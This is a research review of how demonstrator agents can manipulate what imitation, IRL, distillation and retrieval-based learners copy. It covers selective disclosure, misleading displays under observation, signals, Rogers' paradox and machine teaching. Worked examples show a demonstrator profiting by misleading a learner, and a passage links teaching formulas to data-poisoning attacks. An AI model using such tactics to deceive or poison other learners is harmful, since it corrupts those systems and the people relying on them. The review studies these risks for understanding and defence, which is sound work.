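# Agents that manipulate what other learning agents choose to copy

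## What does it mean to manipulate what another agent copies?

Imitation is one of the main ways artificial agents learn. An agent can learn to steer a robot or answer a question by studying a human or artificial agent that already does the task well, rather than by trial and error. This saves time and avoids some dangerous mistakes. But an agent that knows others learn from it can influence what they do later by choosing what they see. Roboticists, security researchers, economists and biologists have each studied parts of this problem, mostly using their own terms.

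A demonstrator is an agent that others learn from, whether or not it means to teach, and a learner is an agent that changes its behaviour as a result. A strategic demonstrator chooses what to show to change what the learner does later.

In the standard formalism, at each step an agent is in a state s, takes an action a and receives a reward, a number that measures how well things went. A policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state, and the agent looks for the policy that collects the most reward over time. Running a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_T, a_T). *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) describes demonstration data as a set of an expert's trajectories. These trajectories don't include the rewards or the expert's reasons for acting, so the learner has to fill in both with assumptions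 about the expert.

### What learners assume about their source

Behaviour cloning treats imitation as supervised learning. The learner takes M recorded pairs of state and action and adjusts its parameters θ to minimise the average loss (1/M) Σ ℓ(aⱼ, f(sⱼ, θ)), where f is the policy's output and the loss ℓ shrinks as that output gets closer to the demonstrator's action. Santana explicitly assumes that the expert acts optimally and that the data show the right action for each state. The procedure doesn't check whether the actions were rewarded. If the demonstrator turned left at a fork on two of three recorded trips, a well-fitted clone turns left with probability two thirds.

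In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the learner infers a reward function that would explain the demonstrator's behaviour and then acts on that function, which helps in situations that no demonstration covered. To do this, it needs a behavioural model, a rule for how an agent with given rewards would act. Most algorithms assume some form of noisy optimality, according to Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In the common Boltzmann version, the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value, so serious mistakes are rare. Even with the right model, several reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) found that very mild errors in the behavioural model can lead to very large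 errors in the inferred reward. They worry that people are more complicated than the models. A demonstrator can also depart from the model on purpose, by choosing its actions to influence what the learner infers.

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) use "demonstration by expert" to name the assumption that the observed agent acts as if the learner did not exist. They also point out that a robot watching a person in the morning can correctly infer that the person wants coffee, but it would be a mistake for the robot to start wanting coffee itself. A learner that adopts an inferred reward as its own assumes that what is good for the demonstrator is good for the learner.

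Other learners earn their own rewards in the same environment and use the demonstrator as a source of hints. *Deception in Social Learning* (Chelărescu, 2021) reviews a design by Ndousse and colleagues in which novices learn by reinforcement while also training to predict what nearby experts will do next. Ndousse and colleagues assume that experts and novices have the same goals. Unlike a clone, these learners can find out from their own rewards that a copied habit works poorly. But they can do so only if they sometimes try the alternative, and a learner that copies well has less reason to try it.

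In distillation, one model, the student, trains on the outputs of another, the teacher. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) distinguishes distillation from imitation by what the learner receives. At a crossroads, an imitator gets a hard label, such as "turn right", while a student gets a soft one, such as 80 per cent right and 20 per cent left, and tries to match the whole distribution. The student therefore also learns from the probabilities of the options the teacher ranks lower, which a teacher can adjust without changing its top choice. A student that sees only text written by the teacher is closer to a behaviour clone. In either case, the student's designers assume that the teacher would have given anyone the same outputs.

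Finally, an agent can reuse stored records without retraining. *Social Learning Through Interactions with Other Agents* (Hillier, Tan and Jiang, 2024) describes a system by Zha and colleagues that turns a person's corrections into entries in a knowledge base. A robot run by a language model retrieves an entry whenever a new situation resembles, in words or images, the one that produced it. The agent assumes that the record is true and that what helped once will help again in a similar case. A bad entry can affect the agent's behavior every time the agent retrieves it.

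### Three means of influence

A demonstrator can exploit these assumptions by selecting among true trajectories, by behaving differently because someone is watching, or by sending signals.

A sender can mislead a receiver without falsifying anything, by choosing which data to show. Economists have studied this in settings such as drug approval, where a company submits its own trial data. Gao (2022), in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, starts from the observation that it is easier to verify that data are real than that they are complete. In the model, a sender may drop any observations it likes, and so can imitate the data that a better state of the world would have produced. Suppose a good method succeeds in 80 per cent of trials and a poor one in 40 per cent. The owner of a poor method with 100 trials has 40 successes and 60 failures. By discarding 50 failures, the owner can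 present 40 successes and 10 failures, all genuine, which match what a good method would yield in 50 trials. This leaves the sender with a smaller dataset, and it fails when the receiver knows how many trials took place. When the receiver does not know, Gao finds that senders with poor results and a lot of data gain, while honest senders with good results and little data suffer, because the receiver cannot tell the two apart.

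Picking the best cases is not always harmful, however. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares the highest values from a large sample with the same number of random draws, and finds that the selected values can be more or less informative to a decision maker than the random ones, depending on how the data are distributed.

Behaving differently under observation requires a greater sacrifice, because the demonstrator gives up reward to produce the trajectory. The trajectory is real and complete, so an audit of the records would find nothing missing. This too can be benign. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Say the person values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. Acting as if alone, the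 person makes two staples, worth 1.02, and a robot that takes this at face value makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot infers indifference and makes 50 of each, worth 50. By giving up 0.02 during the demonstration, the person gains an extra 4.1 afterwards.

Signals are whatever the demonstrator sends apart from doing the task, such as a message, a gesture or a label on a record. Hillier and colleagues note that human demonstrations usually come with explanation and narration, which can draw the learner's attention to particular parts of the process. In some of the multi-agent systems that Chelărescu reviews, agents can give one another rewards, which directly affect the recipient's learning. In Harvest, one of the test environments, apples grow back according to how many remain nearby. Chelărescu imagines an agent there that rewards the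 others for exploring less and keeps most of the apples for itself. A plain message usually takes almost no effort to send, so its influence depends on how much the learner trusts the sender.

People seem to understand this intuitively. In *A cognitive analysis of deception without lying*, Ransom, Voorspoels and colleagues (2017) had participants play a pirate who must give an explorer a hint about buried treasure. The hint may mark only true treasure locations, but a well-chosen set of them can suggest the wrong map. Participants chose misleading hints less often when those hints ruled out more of the false maps. In a second experiment, they misled more when they knew the explorer expected a hint from a teammate, and turned to uninformative hints when the explorer expected one from an opponent. An earlier version, which conveyed suspicion only through the number of deceivers in the crew,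 found no such effect. People may therefore track a listener's suspicion only when it is obvious.

### Teaching, manipulation, deception and tampering

All three means can serve the learner or harm it, so they aren't enough to distinguish a teacher from a manipulator. Biologists can identify teaching without knowing what the teacher is thinking. Under Caro and Hauser's definition, an animal teaches when it changes its behaviour only in front of a naive observer, is worse off or at least gets no immediate benefit, and the observer learns more easily as a result (described in *The cultural evolution of teaching*, Brandl, Mace and Heyes, 2023). By this standard, meerkats and some ants teach. Many psychologists instead require that the teacher intend to help, so they also count lessons that fail.

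The same criteria describe a misleading display if "the observer learns more easily" is replaced with "the observer learns the wrong thing". The same mathematics can also describe both teaching and manipulation. The teacher in *Utility-based Adaptive Teaching Strategies using Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2023) picks the demonstration that most increases the learner's reward after accounting for the cost of teaching. A manipulator solves the same problem but maximizes its own future reward instead. In the model of Ransom and colleagues, a sender who knows the truth h chooses hint x with probability proportional to P(h | x)^α, where P(h | x) is the belief in the truth that the hint would give the receiver. The exponent α is positive for a sender who wants to help and negative for one who wants to hide the truth. Machine teaching, the formal study of choosing examples that bring a learner to a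 set target, covers both helpful and hostile targets.

Most existing definitions of manipulation are about manipulating people. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sorts them along four axes: whether the system has an incentive to influence someone, whether it intends to, whether the influence is covert, and whether it does harm. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) treats manipulation as wrong mainly because the process bypasses the target's capacity to reason, and counts any bad outcomes as a separate harm.

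A process test of that kind is hard to apply to machine learners, because a behaviour clone has no deliberation to bypass and no awareness from which to hide anything. A test based on outcomes is easier to apply, and there is some reason to measure outcomes directly anyway. In experiments with 10,101 participants, Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict whether it changed people's beliefs or behaviour. For learning agents, manipulation could therefore be defined provisionally as steering for the demonstrator's benefit that leaves the learner worse off than honest demonstration would.

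An honest display is what the demonstrator would show if its behaviour had no effect on what the learner did later. For stored records, it is all of them or a random sample. The word "steering" still implies some intent, but an experimenter can test for it by removing the learner, or making it unable to learn, and seeing whether the demonstrator acts differently. An expert that follows its usual habits is not manipulating a clumsy imitator. A demonstrator whose trick fails has attempted manipulation but, on this definition, has not manipulated the learner.

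The definition has two drawbacks. First, it omits covertness, which Carroll and colleagues consider a likely prerequisite for manipulation because someone who knows about an influence and accepts it has been persuaded rather than manipulated. This omission matters little in practice, since a learner that understood the display and could act on that knowledge would seldom copy it. Second, the definition depends on a comparison with something that did not happen. Carroll and colleagues show how contentious such baselines become with people, whose preferences change for many reasons and who disagree about which changes are harmful. When the learner has a fixed reward function, the analyst avoids the dispute over harm but must still choose a baseline.

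Deception is narrower than manipulation in one respect, because it works by producing a false belief. Akbulut and colleagues and Carroll and colleagues both treat it as a special case of manipulation. Carroll and colleagues stress that true statements can also manipulate, as when someone mentions recent crashes to keep a friend off a plane. If the test for manipulation is its outcome, the two categories only overlap, because a demonstrator that hides a dangerous shortcut for the learner's own good deceives without manipulating.

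In tampering, an outsider alters what passes between demonstrator and learner, or what an agent perceives. Chelărescu cites an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which corrupting one agent's observations cut a cooperating team's win rate in the video game StarCraft II from 98.9 per cent to zero. Checking that the data arrived as sent can expose an outsider, but it can't expose a demonstrator that manipulates the learner through actions it really took.

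### A worked example with two routes

A demonstrator knows two routes to the same place. The short route gives a reward of 10 to an agent using it alone, or 7 each to two agents sharing it. The long route gives each user 6, whether or not it is shared. The learner, which knows none of this, watches the demonstrator for k rounds without travelling, then spends N rounds copying what it saw without looking again.

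An honest demonstrator takes the short route throughout. It earns 10 a round while the learner watches and 7 a round once the learner joins it, which makes 10k + 7N. A misleading demonstrator takes the long route while the learner watches, then switches to the short route and has it to itself, for a total of 6k + 10N. Each round of display costs it 4 and each round of copying returns 3, so misleading pays when N exceeds 4k/3. With three rounds of watching, the two strategies tie at four rounds of copying, and misleading wins from the fifth. With ten rounds of copying the sums are these:

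| k = 3, N = 10 | Honest display | Misleading display |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator, while watched | 30 | 18 |
| Demonstrator, afterwards | 70 | 100 |
| Demonstrator, total | 100 | 118 |
| Learner | 70 | 60 |

The demonstrator gains 18 and the learner loses 10, which meets the definition. Whether the learner has also been deceived depends on how it learns. A behaviour clone copies the choice of the long route without forming any belief about either route's reward. An IRL learner does form a belief about the rewards. Under a Boltzmann model with the noise parameter set to one, a traveller whose reward was 10 on the short route and 6 on the long would choose the long one about 1.8 per cent of the time, and three times in a row about six times in a million, so the learner will conclude that the long route has the higher reward.

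The demonstrator and the learner together earn 178 under misleading display and only 170 under honest display, because splitting up relieves the congestion. Chelărescu suggests thinking of deception among learning agents as a way of reaching an arrangement that is worse for the population as a whole, and by that test this demonstrator does not deceive. Whether the learner is worse off depends on the baseline. Watching leaves it 60 better off than staying at home and earning nothing, but 5 worse off than tossing a coin each round, which would earn it an expected 65. Only the comparison with honest display isolates the effect of the demonstrator's choice of what to show.

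The demonstrator could have manipulated the learner in other ways and kept more points. If it had records of old trips on both routes, it could share only the long ones and keep using the short route unseen, for a total of 130. Telling the learner that the short route is closed would save the same 12 points. But a learner that knew how many trips were recorded would notice that some were missing, and one that drove past the short route would see that it was open. Neither check would expose a demonstrator that really drove the long way for three rounds.

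The result also depends on the learner having stopped watching. Suppose the learner instead travels from the start and in each round copies what the demonstrator did in the previous one. The demonstrator's best plan is then to alternate between the routes, always taking the one the learner is not on. Each of them alternately earns 10 and 6, for an average of 8, whereas with honest display they would share the short route and earn 7 each. The demonstrator benefits from steering the learner, but this is not manipulation because the learner benefits just as much.

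## When do learning agents copy others at all?

The learner in the two-route example copied by assumption, and a behaviour clone copies by construction. But many agents learn by reinforcement. They try actions and repeat those that brought them high rewards. Nothing in that procedure requires them to imitate anyone. A demonstrator can mislead such a learner only if the learner has learned to use other agents' behaviour as information, and in experiments this happens under fairly specific conditions.

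### When watching pays

In *Observational Learning by Reinforcement Learning*, Borsa, Heess and colleagues (2019) put a learner and a "teacher" in a grid of two rooms with a goal in one of eight corners. The teacher knew where the goal was and walked to it, ignoring the learner. The learner used a standard algorithm with no added mechanism for modelling other agents, and earned reward only by reaching the goal itself. When the learner could see the goal, the teacher's presence didn't affect how fast or how well it learned. When the goal was hidden, the learner at first did no better than one on its own, then began to use the teacher and reached the goal in fewer steps. In a larger layout, lone learners sometimes never found the hidden goal, while those with a teacher found it almost at once.

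Learners that could see only their immediate surroundings learned to look for the teacher, stay close and follow it to the goal, even in a nine-room layout they had never seen. When the teacher was absent, they waited for it in the starting room.

In another variant, two fruits looked identical to the learner. One gave the learner +1 and the teacher −1, and the other did the reverse. A learner with memory worked out which fruit the teacher was heading for and took the other one. These agents learn whatever relation holds between the teacher's behaviour and their own reward, rather than simply learning to imitate, so a teacher whose interests always oppose theirs is still useful to them. A teacher that was reliable during training and misleading afterwards would be much more dangerous, though Borsa and colleagues did not test one.

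*Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ndousse, Eck and colleagues, 2021) reports a case in which ordinary learners did not benefit from experts. In its Goal Cycle task, agents must repeatedly visit three identical tiles in a small grid in a hidden order. The first tile visited always gives +1. Each later tile gives +1 if it is visited in the right order and −1.5 if it is not. Novices trained alone stopped after the first tile. Novices trained beside two experts did the same in all five runs.

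A common learning rule changes an agent's policy in the direction Σ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) Rₜ, where Rₜ is the reward that the learner itself collects from step t onwards. If a novice watches an expert unlock a door but earns nothing in that episode, every Rₜ is zero and so is the update. Ndousse and colleagues therefore gave the novice a second task, predicting what it would see next. An expert that does something unexpected causes a prediction error whether or not the novice earns anything, so the novice's network has to represent what experts do. With this addition, the novice ended up outperforming the experts in most runs, although it failed completely in some. The successful novices waited while an expert tried the tiles and took the penalties, then followed the expert.

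The task also had to penalize mistakes made during exploration. When Ndousse and colleagues removed this penalty, novices learned to do the task alone instead of relying on the experts.

Novices beside imperfect experts still did better than novices alone, but they overtook those experts in only one run in five. In a maze, adding two agents that moved at random did not stop novices from benefiting from the expert. This is only mildly reassuring, because an agent that moves at random is easy to tell from one with a purpose. In Goal Cycle, novices could also see how successful an agent was, because its colour shifted from red to blue as it earned rewards, and no agent could fake this signal.

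Without such a badge, a learner has to judge others by its own experience. Mirzaei, Shariatpanahi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Expertise of Non-Expert and Diverse Agents in Social Bandit Learning*, built such a learner, which sees what others choose but not what they earn. The learner has most to gain from copying in the early trials, but they point out that its judgments of others are least accurate then, because it has little experience to go on.

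### Remembering what the expert did

For the manipulation in the two-route example to work, the learner must remember the expert's behavior, not just follow it, because the false lesson takes effect after the learner has stopped watching. Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023), in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, trained agents at Google DeepMind to remember an expert's behavior in a three-dimensional version of Goal Cycle. The agents had a memory and an extra training task, predicting where the other player was, which made them attend to the expert. The expert also vanished and reappeared at random during training, so an agent that could only follow lost reward whenever the expert was gone. Agents trained without the memory, the expert or the prediction task scored nothing.

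To measure the effect, Bhoopchand and colleagues defined a transmission score:

CT = ½ (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ (A_half − A_solo)/E

Here E is the expert's score, and the three A terms are the learner's scores with the expert present throughout, absent throughout, and present for the first half only. Suppose the expert scores 20 and the learner scores 0 alone. If the learner follows perfectly but forgets as soon as the expert leaves, it scores 20 with the expert present throughout and 10 when the expert leaves halfway, so the formula gives 0.75. If it also remembers, it scores 20 both times and the formula gives 1. If it ignores the expert, the result is 0. The formula measures benefit, so the result could be negative for a learner that faithfully copied a harmful demonstration.

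In a simple world, the score climbed to 0.75 as the agent learned to follow the expert, then approached 1 as it learned to remember. The score then fell towards 0 while the agent's rewards kept rising, because the agent had learned to find the right order by experiment. Copying was temporary but apparently necessary, since agents trained without an expert made no progress.

Two further tests by Bhoopchand and colleagues bear directly on manipulation. In the first, the agent earned the same reward for going round the goals in either direction. Over 1,000 trials, every complete circuit it made went in the direction the expert had shown. In the second, the expert demonstrated a wrong order. The agent followed it and kept repeating it after the expert had left, even though it lost a point for each wrong goal. The researchers show this for a single episode and don't say how often it happens. They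 attribute it to the agent having met only near-perfect experts in training, which gave it no reason to stop copying one.

### An open world with no measurable copying

Ye, Tao and Jaques (2025), in *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning*, tried similar methods in a much less tidy setting. Their Multi-Agent Craftax is a survival game in the style of Minecraft with 22 achievements, such as making a pickaxe or eating a cow. A new agent trained alongside experts that it could see for the whole episode, for the first 50 steps, or not at all. The experts averaged 15.84 achievements, and the learners scored as follows:

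| Learner sees the experts | Standard training | With added prediction task |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 15.44 | not tested |
| First 50 steps | 14.68 | 15.12 |
| Whole episode | 14.44 | 15.44 |

The transmission score was −0.056 ± 0.083 without the prediction task and −0.010 ± 0.080 with it, so neither score differs measurably from zero. Ye and colleagues suggest that the agents rarely stayed in view of one another. When they rewarded agents for staying close, the agents did so but achieved less, probably because following another agent leaves less time for exploring and gathering resources.

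This null result is weak evidence against copying, because learners that never saw an expert were already within half an achievement of the experts. Even if copying had closed that gap entirely, the transmission score would have been only about 0.025, well inside the margin of error. The experiment therefore can't show whether these learners would copy an expert far better than themselves.

The agents did affect one another through the objects they left behind. When Ye and colleagues trained several agents together from scratch, more than 90 per cent of the crafting tables that agents used were ones another agent had built. An agent can influence others in this way even if none of them is watching it.

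### Copying choices and copying values

Once a learner does copy, the lasting effect depends on what it takes from the demonstrator. Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, compared two simple rules in simulation. Under the first, the learner copies choices. It mixes its own policy with one that moves towards the expert:

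π = (1 − ω) π_own + ω π_expert

The weight ω sets how much the learner defers. Under the second rule, the learner copies values. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of how good each action is in each state, and adds a fixed bonus κ to an action's estimate whenever it sees the expert take that action. The learners searched a walled grid for rewards worth up to 75, for ten episodes with an expert and then ten without one.

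All the copiers beat all the solo learners while the expert was there. After the expert left, the value copiers performed as before. The choice copiers that had also learned a map of where each action leads could plan with it, and they eventually overtook everyone. The choice copiers without a map did worse than similar agents that had never seen an expert, because they had hardly explored beyond the expert's paths. Keßler and colleagues had tuned the copiers' settings, including ω, on the episodes with the expert present, which probably made their performance without the expert even worse.

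The expert in these simulations was always honest, but a second experiment made its lessons out of date by swapping two of the rewards after it left. The value copiers' performance dropped at first, since their bonuses could now lead them to the wrong place. Copiers of either kind recovered if they had a map. A misleading demonstrator might have similar effects. It would stop influencing a choice copier's actions when it left, though the copier might have learned very little. A value copier would keep the false estimate until its own experience corrected it, which may never happen. Keßler and colleagues noticed that agents with two equally good routes to a reward settled on one and stopped updating their estimates of the other.

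### Why copying spreads until it stops paying

The value of copying also depends on how many others in the population copy. Alan Rogers showed in 1988 that copying that takes little effort can spread through a population without making it better off, a result known as Rogers' paradox.

Suppose that the right behaviour is worth 1, and that with probability u the world changes in each generation and makes the old behaviour worthless. An agent that finds out for itself pays a cost c and is always right, so it earns 1 − c. A copier pays nothing and copies a random member of the previous generation. It earns a, the probability that what it copied is still right. If a share h of the population finds out for itself, a settles at

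a = (1 − u)h / [1 − (1 − u)(1 − h)]

With u = 0.05 and c = 0.3, the payoffs are these:

| Share finding out for themselves | Payoff to each of them | Payoff to each copier | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 25% | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| 12.3% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 5% | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

Agents switch to copying while copiers earn more, and stop only when the two payoffs are equal. By then the average is back to 0.70, which is what everyone would earn if nobody copied. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) gives the share still finding out for themselves at that point as u(1 − c)/[c(1 − u)], or about one in eight here. The paper applies this result to people who ask a language model instead of finding out for themselves, and whose writing then trains the next language model. The strict paradox holds only if everyone faces the same cost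 of learning. If costs differ, those with high costs do gain from copying. If copiers repeat whatever the majority of their sources say, the share who must find out for themselves rises from 12 to 32 per cent, because a new truth takes longer to win a majority.

Copiers in Rogers' model make mistakes only because the world has changed. Suppose that manipulators also spoil 5 per cent of all copies. If the proportion of copiers stays the same, a copier's payoff drops from 0.70 to 0.56. Agents now do better by finding out for themselves, so some copiers switch until, by Le's formula for imperfect copying, about 21 per cent of the population is finding out for itself, more than before, and everyone's payoff is 0.70 again.

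That recovery depends on agents giving up copying when it yields low payoffs, and agents built on language models may not. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) reports an experiment in which groups of sixteen such agents searched a grid for high payoffs, each seeing the choices and earnings of three neighbours. The agents copied their neighbours' positions largely regardless of the payoffs there. Outside the laboratory, *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) studied thousands of AI agents that used a public wiki to help one another pass a timed test. The study reproduced most of the group's collective patterns with simple models in which agents copy whatever they happen to see.

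Better advice about when to copy does not necessarily help either. In *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025) simulated a population that could learn from an AI system, which in turn learned from the population. Blocking access to the system whenever agents would have done better learning alone did not change the long-run result. The result improved when agents could look at the system's answer and find out for themselves if it was wrong.

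This works only if checking takes little away from an agent's payoff. In Le's version, an agent that gives up 0.05 to check, and relearns when necessary, raises the average payoff from 0.70 to 0.93. Once checking takes away more than c(1 − c), which is 0.21 here, it is no longer better than learning from scratch, and the average payoff falls back to 0.70. A manipulator therefore only needs to make a false lesson hard enough to check that few agents bother.

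## How far can a teacher steer a learner by choosing examples?

A demonstrator can influence a learner that copies it by choosing what to demonstrate. Most of the theory on this comes from machine teaching and assumes a helpful teacher. It is still relevant to manipulation because it shows how much a demonstrator can achieve with a few examples when it knows exactly how the learner works, and how much of that influence depends on this knowledge.

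### The teacher's problem

Machine learning starts with a training set and looks for a model. Machine teaching starts with a target model, θ*, and looks for a training set D that will lead the learner to it. *One-shot Machine Teaching* (2022) gives a formula for the teacher's problem, which in slightly simplified notation is

minimise distance(θ̂, θ*) + λ · cost(D), where θ̂ = Learn(D)

Here θ̂ is the model the learner learns from D, and the cost is usually the number of examples. The constant λ sets how much accuracy the teacher will give up for a smaller training set. The problem has two levels because learning is usually an optimisation too. The learner chooses the model that best fits D, and the teacher chooses D with that choice in mind.

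The teacher's problem is hard to solve in general, as Zhu (2013) notes in *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family*. For some learners, though, the teacher can replace the learner's optimisation with the conditions its solution must satisfy, which leaves a single optimisation. *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019) describes how researchers did this for linear and logistic regression to design poisoning attacks, which use the same formula with a harmful target.

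The teaching dimension of a target is the size of the smallest training set that teaches it. Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, illustrate it with a learner that must find a threshold between 0 and 1. Numbers below the threshold are labelled 0, and the rest are labelled 1. From any set of labelled numbers, the learner can tell only that the threshold lies between the highest number labelled 0 and the lowest number labelled 1. If the numbers are random, it takes about 2,000 of them to narrow this gap to an average of 0.001. A learner that chooses which numbers to ask about can halve the gap each time, and needs ten. A teacher who knows that the threshold is 0.6 needs only two examples, such as 0.5995 labelled 0 and 0.6005 labelled 1. For more precision, the teacher moves them closer together, so the teaching dimension is two however small the permitted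 error.

The best examples also depend on how the learner chooses among the models that fit. Liu and Zhu (2015), in *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners*, point out that earlier work assumed learners that keep every hypothesis consistent with the data, whereas modern learners pick one by optimisation. A learner that always puts the threshold halfway between the highest example labelled 0 and the lowest labelled 1 will learn a threshold of exactly 0.6 from the examples 0.5 and 0.7. A learner that puts the threshold at the lowest example labelled 1 will learn 0.7 from the same two examples. A teacher can easily mislead this second learner into learning any threshold above 0.6, without false labels, by choosing which examples labelled 1 to show.

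### Choosing demonstrations for an IRL learner

Researchers have since applied the framework to learners that copy behaviour, including behaviour clones in *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* (2023). The version for inverse reinforcement learning shows most clearly what a learner can conclude from a single demonstrated choice. Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, R(s) = w · φ(s). The vector φ(s) lists the features of a state, such as the colour of a cell, and w gives their weights. Let μ(s, a) be the total of each feature that the demonstrator can expect to collect by taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, with later steps counting for less. If the demonstrator chooses a when it could have chosen b, the learner can infer that

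w · [μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)] ≥ 0

Each inequality of this kind rules out half of all possible weights. The weights that satisfy the inequalities from all the demonstrator's choices are exactly those that make its policy optimal. The teacher therefore doesn't need to convey the true weights, because any others in this set lead to the same behaviour, except trivial ones that give every state the same reward.

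One of Brown and Niekum's examples is a grid three cells wide and two high. The goal is in the top left corner, the cell to its right is grey, and the others are white. Starting from the top right corner, the demonstrator takes the longer route through white cells to avoid the grey one. With a discount factor of 0.9, this choice implies that w_grey ≤ 2.539 w_white. If entering a white cell gives a reward of -1, entering the grey one must give -2.539 or lower. The demonstration also shows that white cells have no positive value, since otherwise the demonstrator would have stayed in them to collect more reward. These two facts define the whole set of suitable weights, so one demonstration is enough. A demonstration from a less useful starting point shows only that neither colour has positive value and that grey is no better than white. A learner could conclude from it that the two are equally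 bad, and would then cut across the grey cell.

To find good demonstrations in larger problems, Brown and Niekum compute the optimal policy and write down the inequality for each state and each rejected action. Most of these inequalities are redundant, so they go through them one at a time and use linear programming to drop any that the remaining ones imply. They then run the optimal policy from each possible starting state and record which of the remaining inequalities each trajectory reveals. Finally, they repeatedly select the trajectory that reveals the most inequalities not yet covered, until all are covered. This is the standard greedy method for set cover, the problem of covering a list of items with as few sets as possible.

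They tested the method on 20 random grids of 81 cells with eight features. Each demonstration was a single state and the action taken there. They compared the method with random selection and with an earlier method by Cakmak and Lopes, which adds demonstrations as long as they shrink the estimated volume of possible weights.

| How the teacher chose | Demonstrations | Wrong actions by learner | Reward lost | Computing time |
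|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set cover | 17.2 | 0.67% | 0.001 | 1 second |
| Set cover, redundant inequalities kept | 66.7 | 0.62% | 0.001 | 12 seconds |
| At random | 17.7 | 10.1% | 0.015 | none |
| Shrinking the volume | 8.5 | 18.6% | 0.555 | almost 3 hours |

Choosing demonstrations well cut the learner's mistakes by a factor of 15 compared with using about the same number of random ones, but the gain in reward was much smaller. The learner lost only 0.015 in reward with random demonstrations, so most of its mistakes must have been minor. The volume method did badly because it stopped too early. A learner that chooses its own questions may also have less need for a teacher to select examples, since the best questioning strategy in a separate test did almost as well as the set cover method.

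Brown and Niekum's teacher always acts optimally and chooses only where to start, so every inequality it reveals about the reward is true. Such a teacher can keep a learner that uses only these inequalities ignorant, but can't make it rule out the true reward. A learner loses this protection if it also draws conclusions from which demonstrations the teacher chose. Brown and Niekum built such a learner, and in a simulated ball-sorting task it learned faster from well-chosen demonstrations than a standard learner did. It assumes that its teacher picks informative demonstrations, so it assigns less probability to a reward function if a good teacher of that function would have shown something more informative. A teacher could therefore mislead it by withholding the most useful demonstrations, though Brown and Niekum did not test this.

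### Showing and doing

A teacher can also choose among several good ways to do the task. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, compare a demonstrator who is just doing a task with one who is showing it to someone. They assume that an observer sees a trajectory j and works out the probability of each possible reward function R by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the demonstrator is only doing the task and sometimes makes mistakes. A demonstrator who is showing then chooses trajectories according to

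P_showing(j | R) ∝ P_observer(R | j)^α

The larger α is, the more consistently the demonstrator picks the trajectory that best conveys R. Ransom and colleagues use a rule of the same form for hints about buried treasure.

Ho and colleagues prove the main consequence in another grid, three cells wide and two high. Suppose the demonstrator starts in the bottom middle cell and there are two possible goals, X in the top left corner and Y in the top right. Two routes reach X in two steps. The inner route goes up and then left, and the outer route goes left and then up. Someone heading for X has no reason to prefer either route. Someone heading for Y might well go up and then turn the wrong way by mistake, but would be unlikely to start by going left. The following probabilities are invented but satisfy the conditions of the proof. The last column applies to a demonstrator who is showing X with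 α = 10.

| Route | Probability if the goal is X | Probability if the goal is Y | Observer's belief in X | Chosen when showing X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 77% |
| Inner | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 23% |

After seeing the outer route, the observer's belief that the goal is X is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.02), or about 0.96. After seeing the inner route, it is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.08), or about 0.85. The two routes are equally likely when the goal is X, so the beliefs differ only because the inner route is more likely when the goal is Y. With α = 1, the preference for the outer route is much weaker, at 48 per cent against 42 per cent for the inner one.

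People also choose more informative actions when they are teaching. In an online experiment with 60 participants, some earned a bonus for reaching a goal, while others earned one based on how well a partner did after seeing their route. The second group took the more informative route in 1.82 of 3 trials on average, compared with 1.05 in the first group. In another experiment, tiles of some colours were safe and others lost participants points. People who were demonstrating the task walked over several safe colours and revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for people who were just doing the task. Both groups earned about the same, because extra steps on safe tiles carried no penalty.

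Ho and colleagues then gave these trajectories to a standard IRL algorithm, which assumes that every demonstrator is just doing the task. It still learned the true rewards more accurately from people who were showing the task than from people who were only doing it. A demonstrator can therefore steer a learner that doesn't model the demonstrator as a teacher.

### Giving up reward to inform

Unlike those demonstrators, the person who made one paperclip and one staple to inform a watching robot had to give up some reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues work out when this is worthwhile. In their example, a paperclip is worth v to the person and a staple is worth 1 − v, and the robot assumes that the person acts as if alone.

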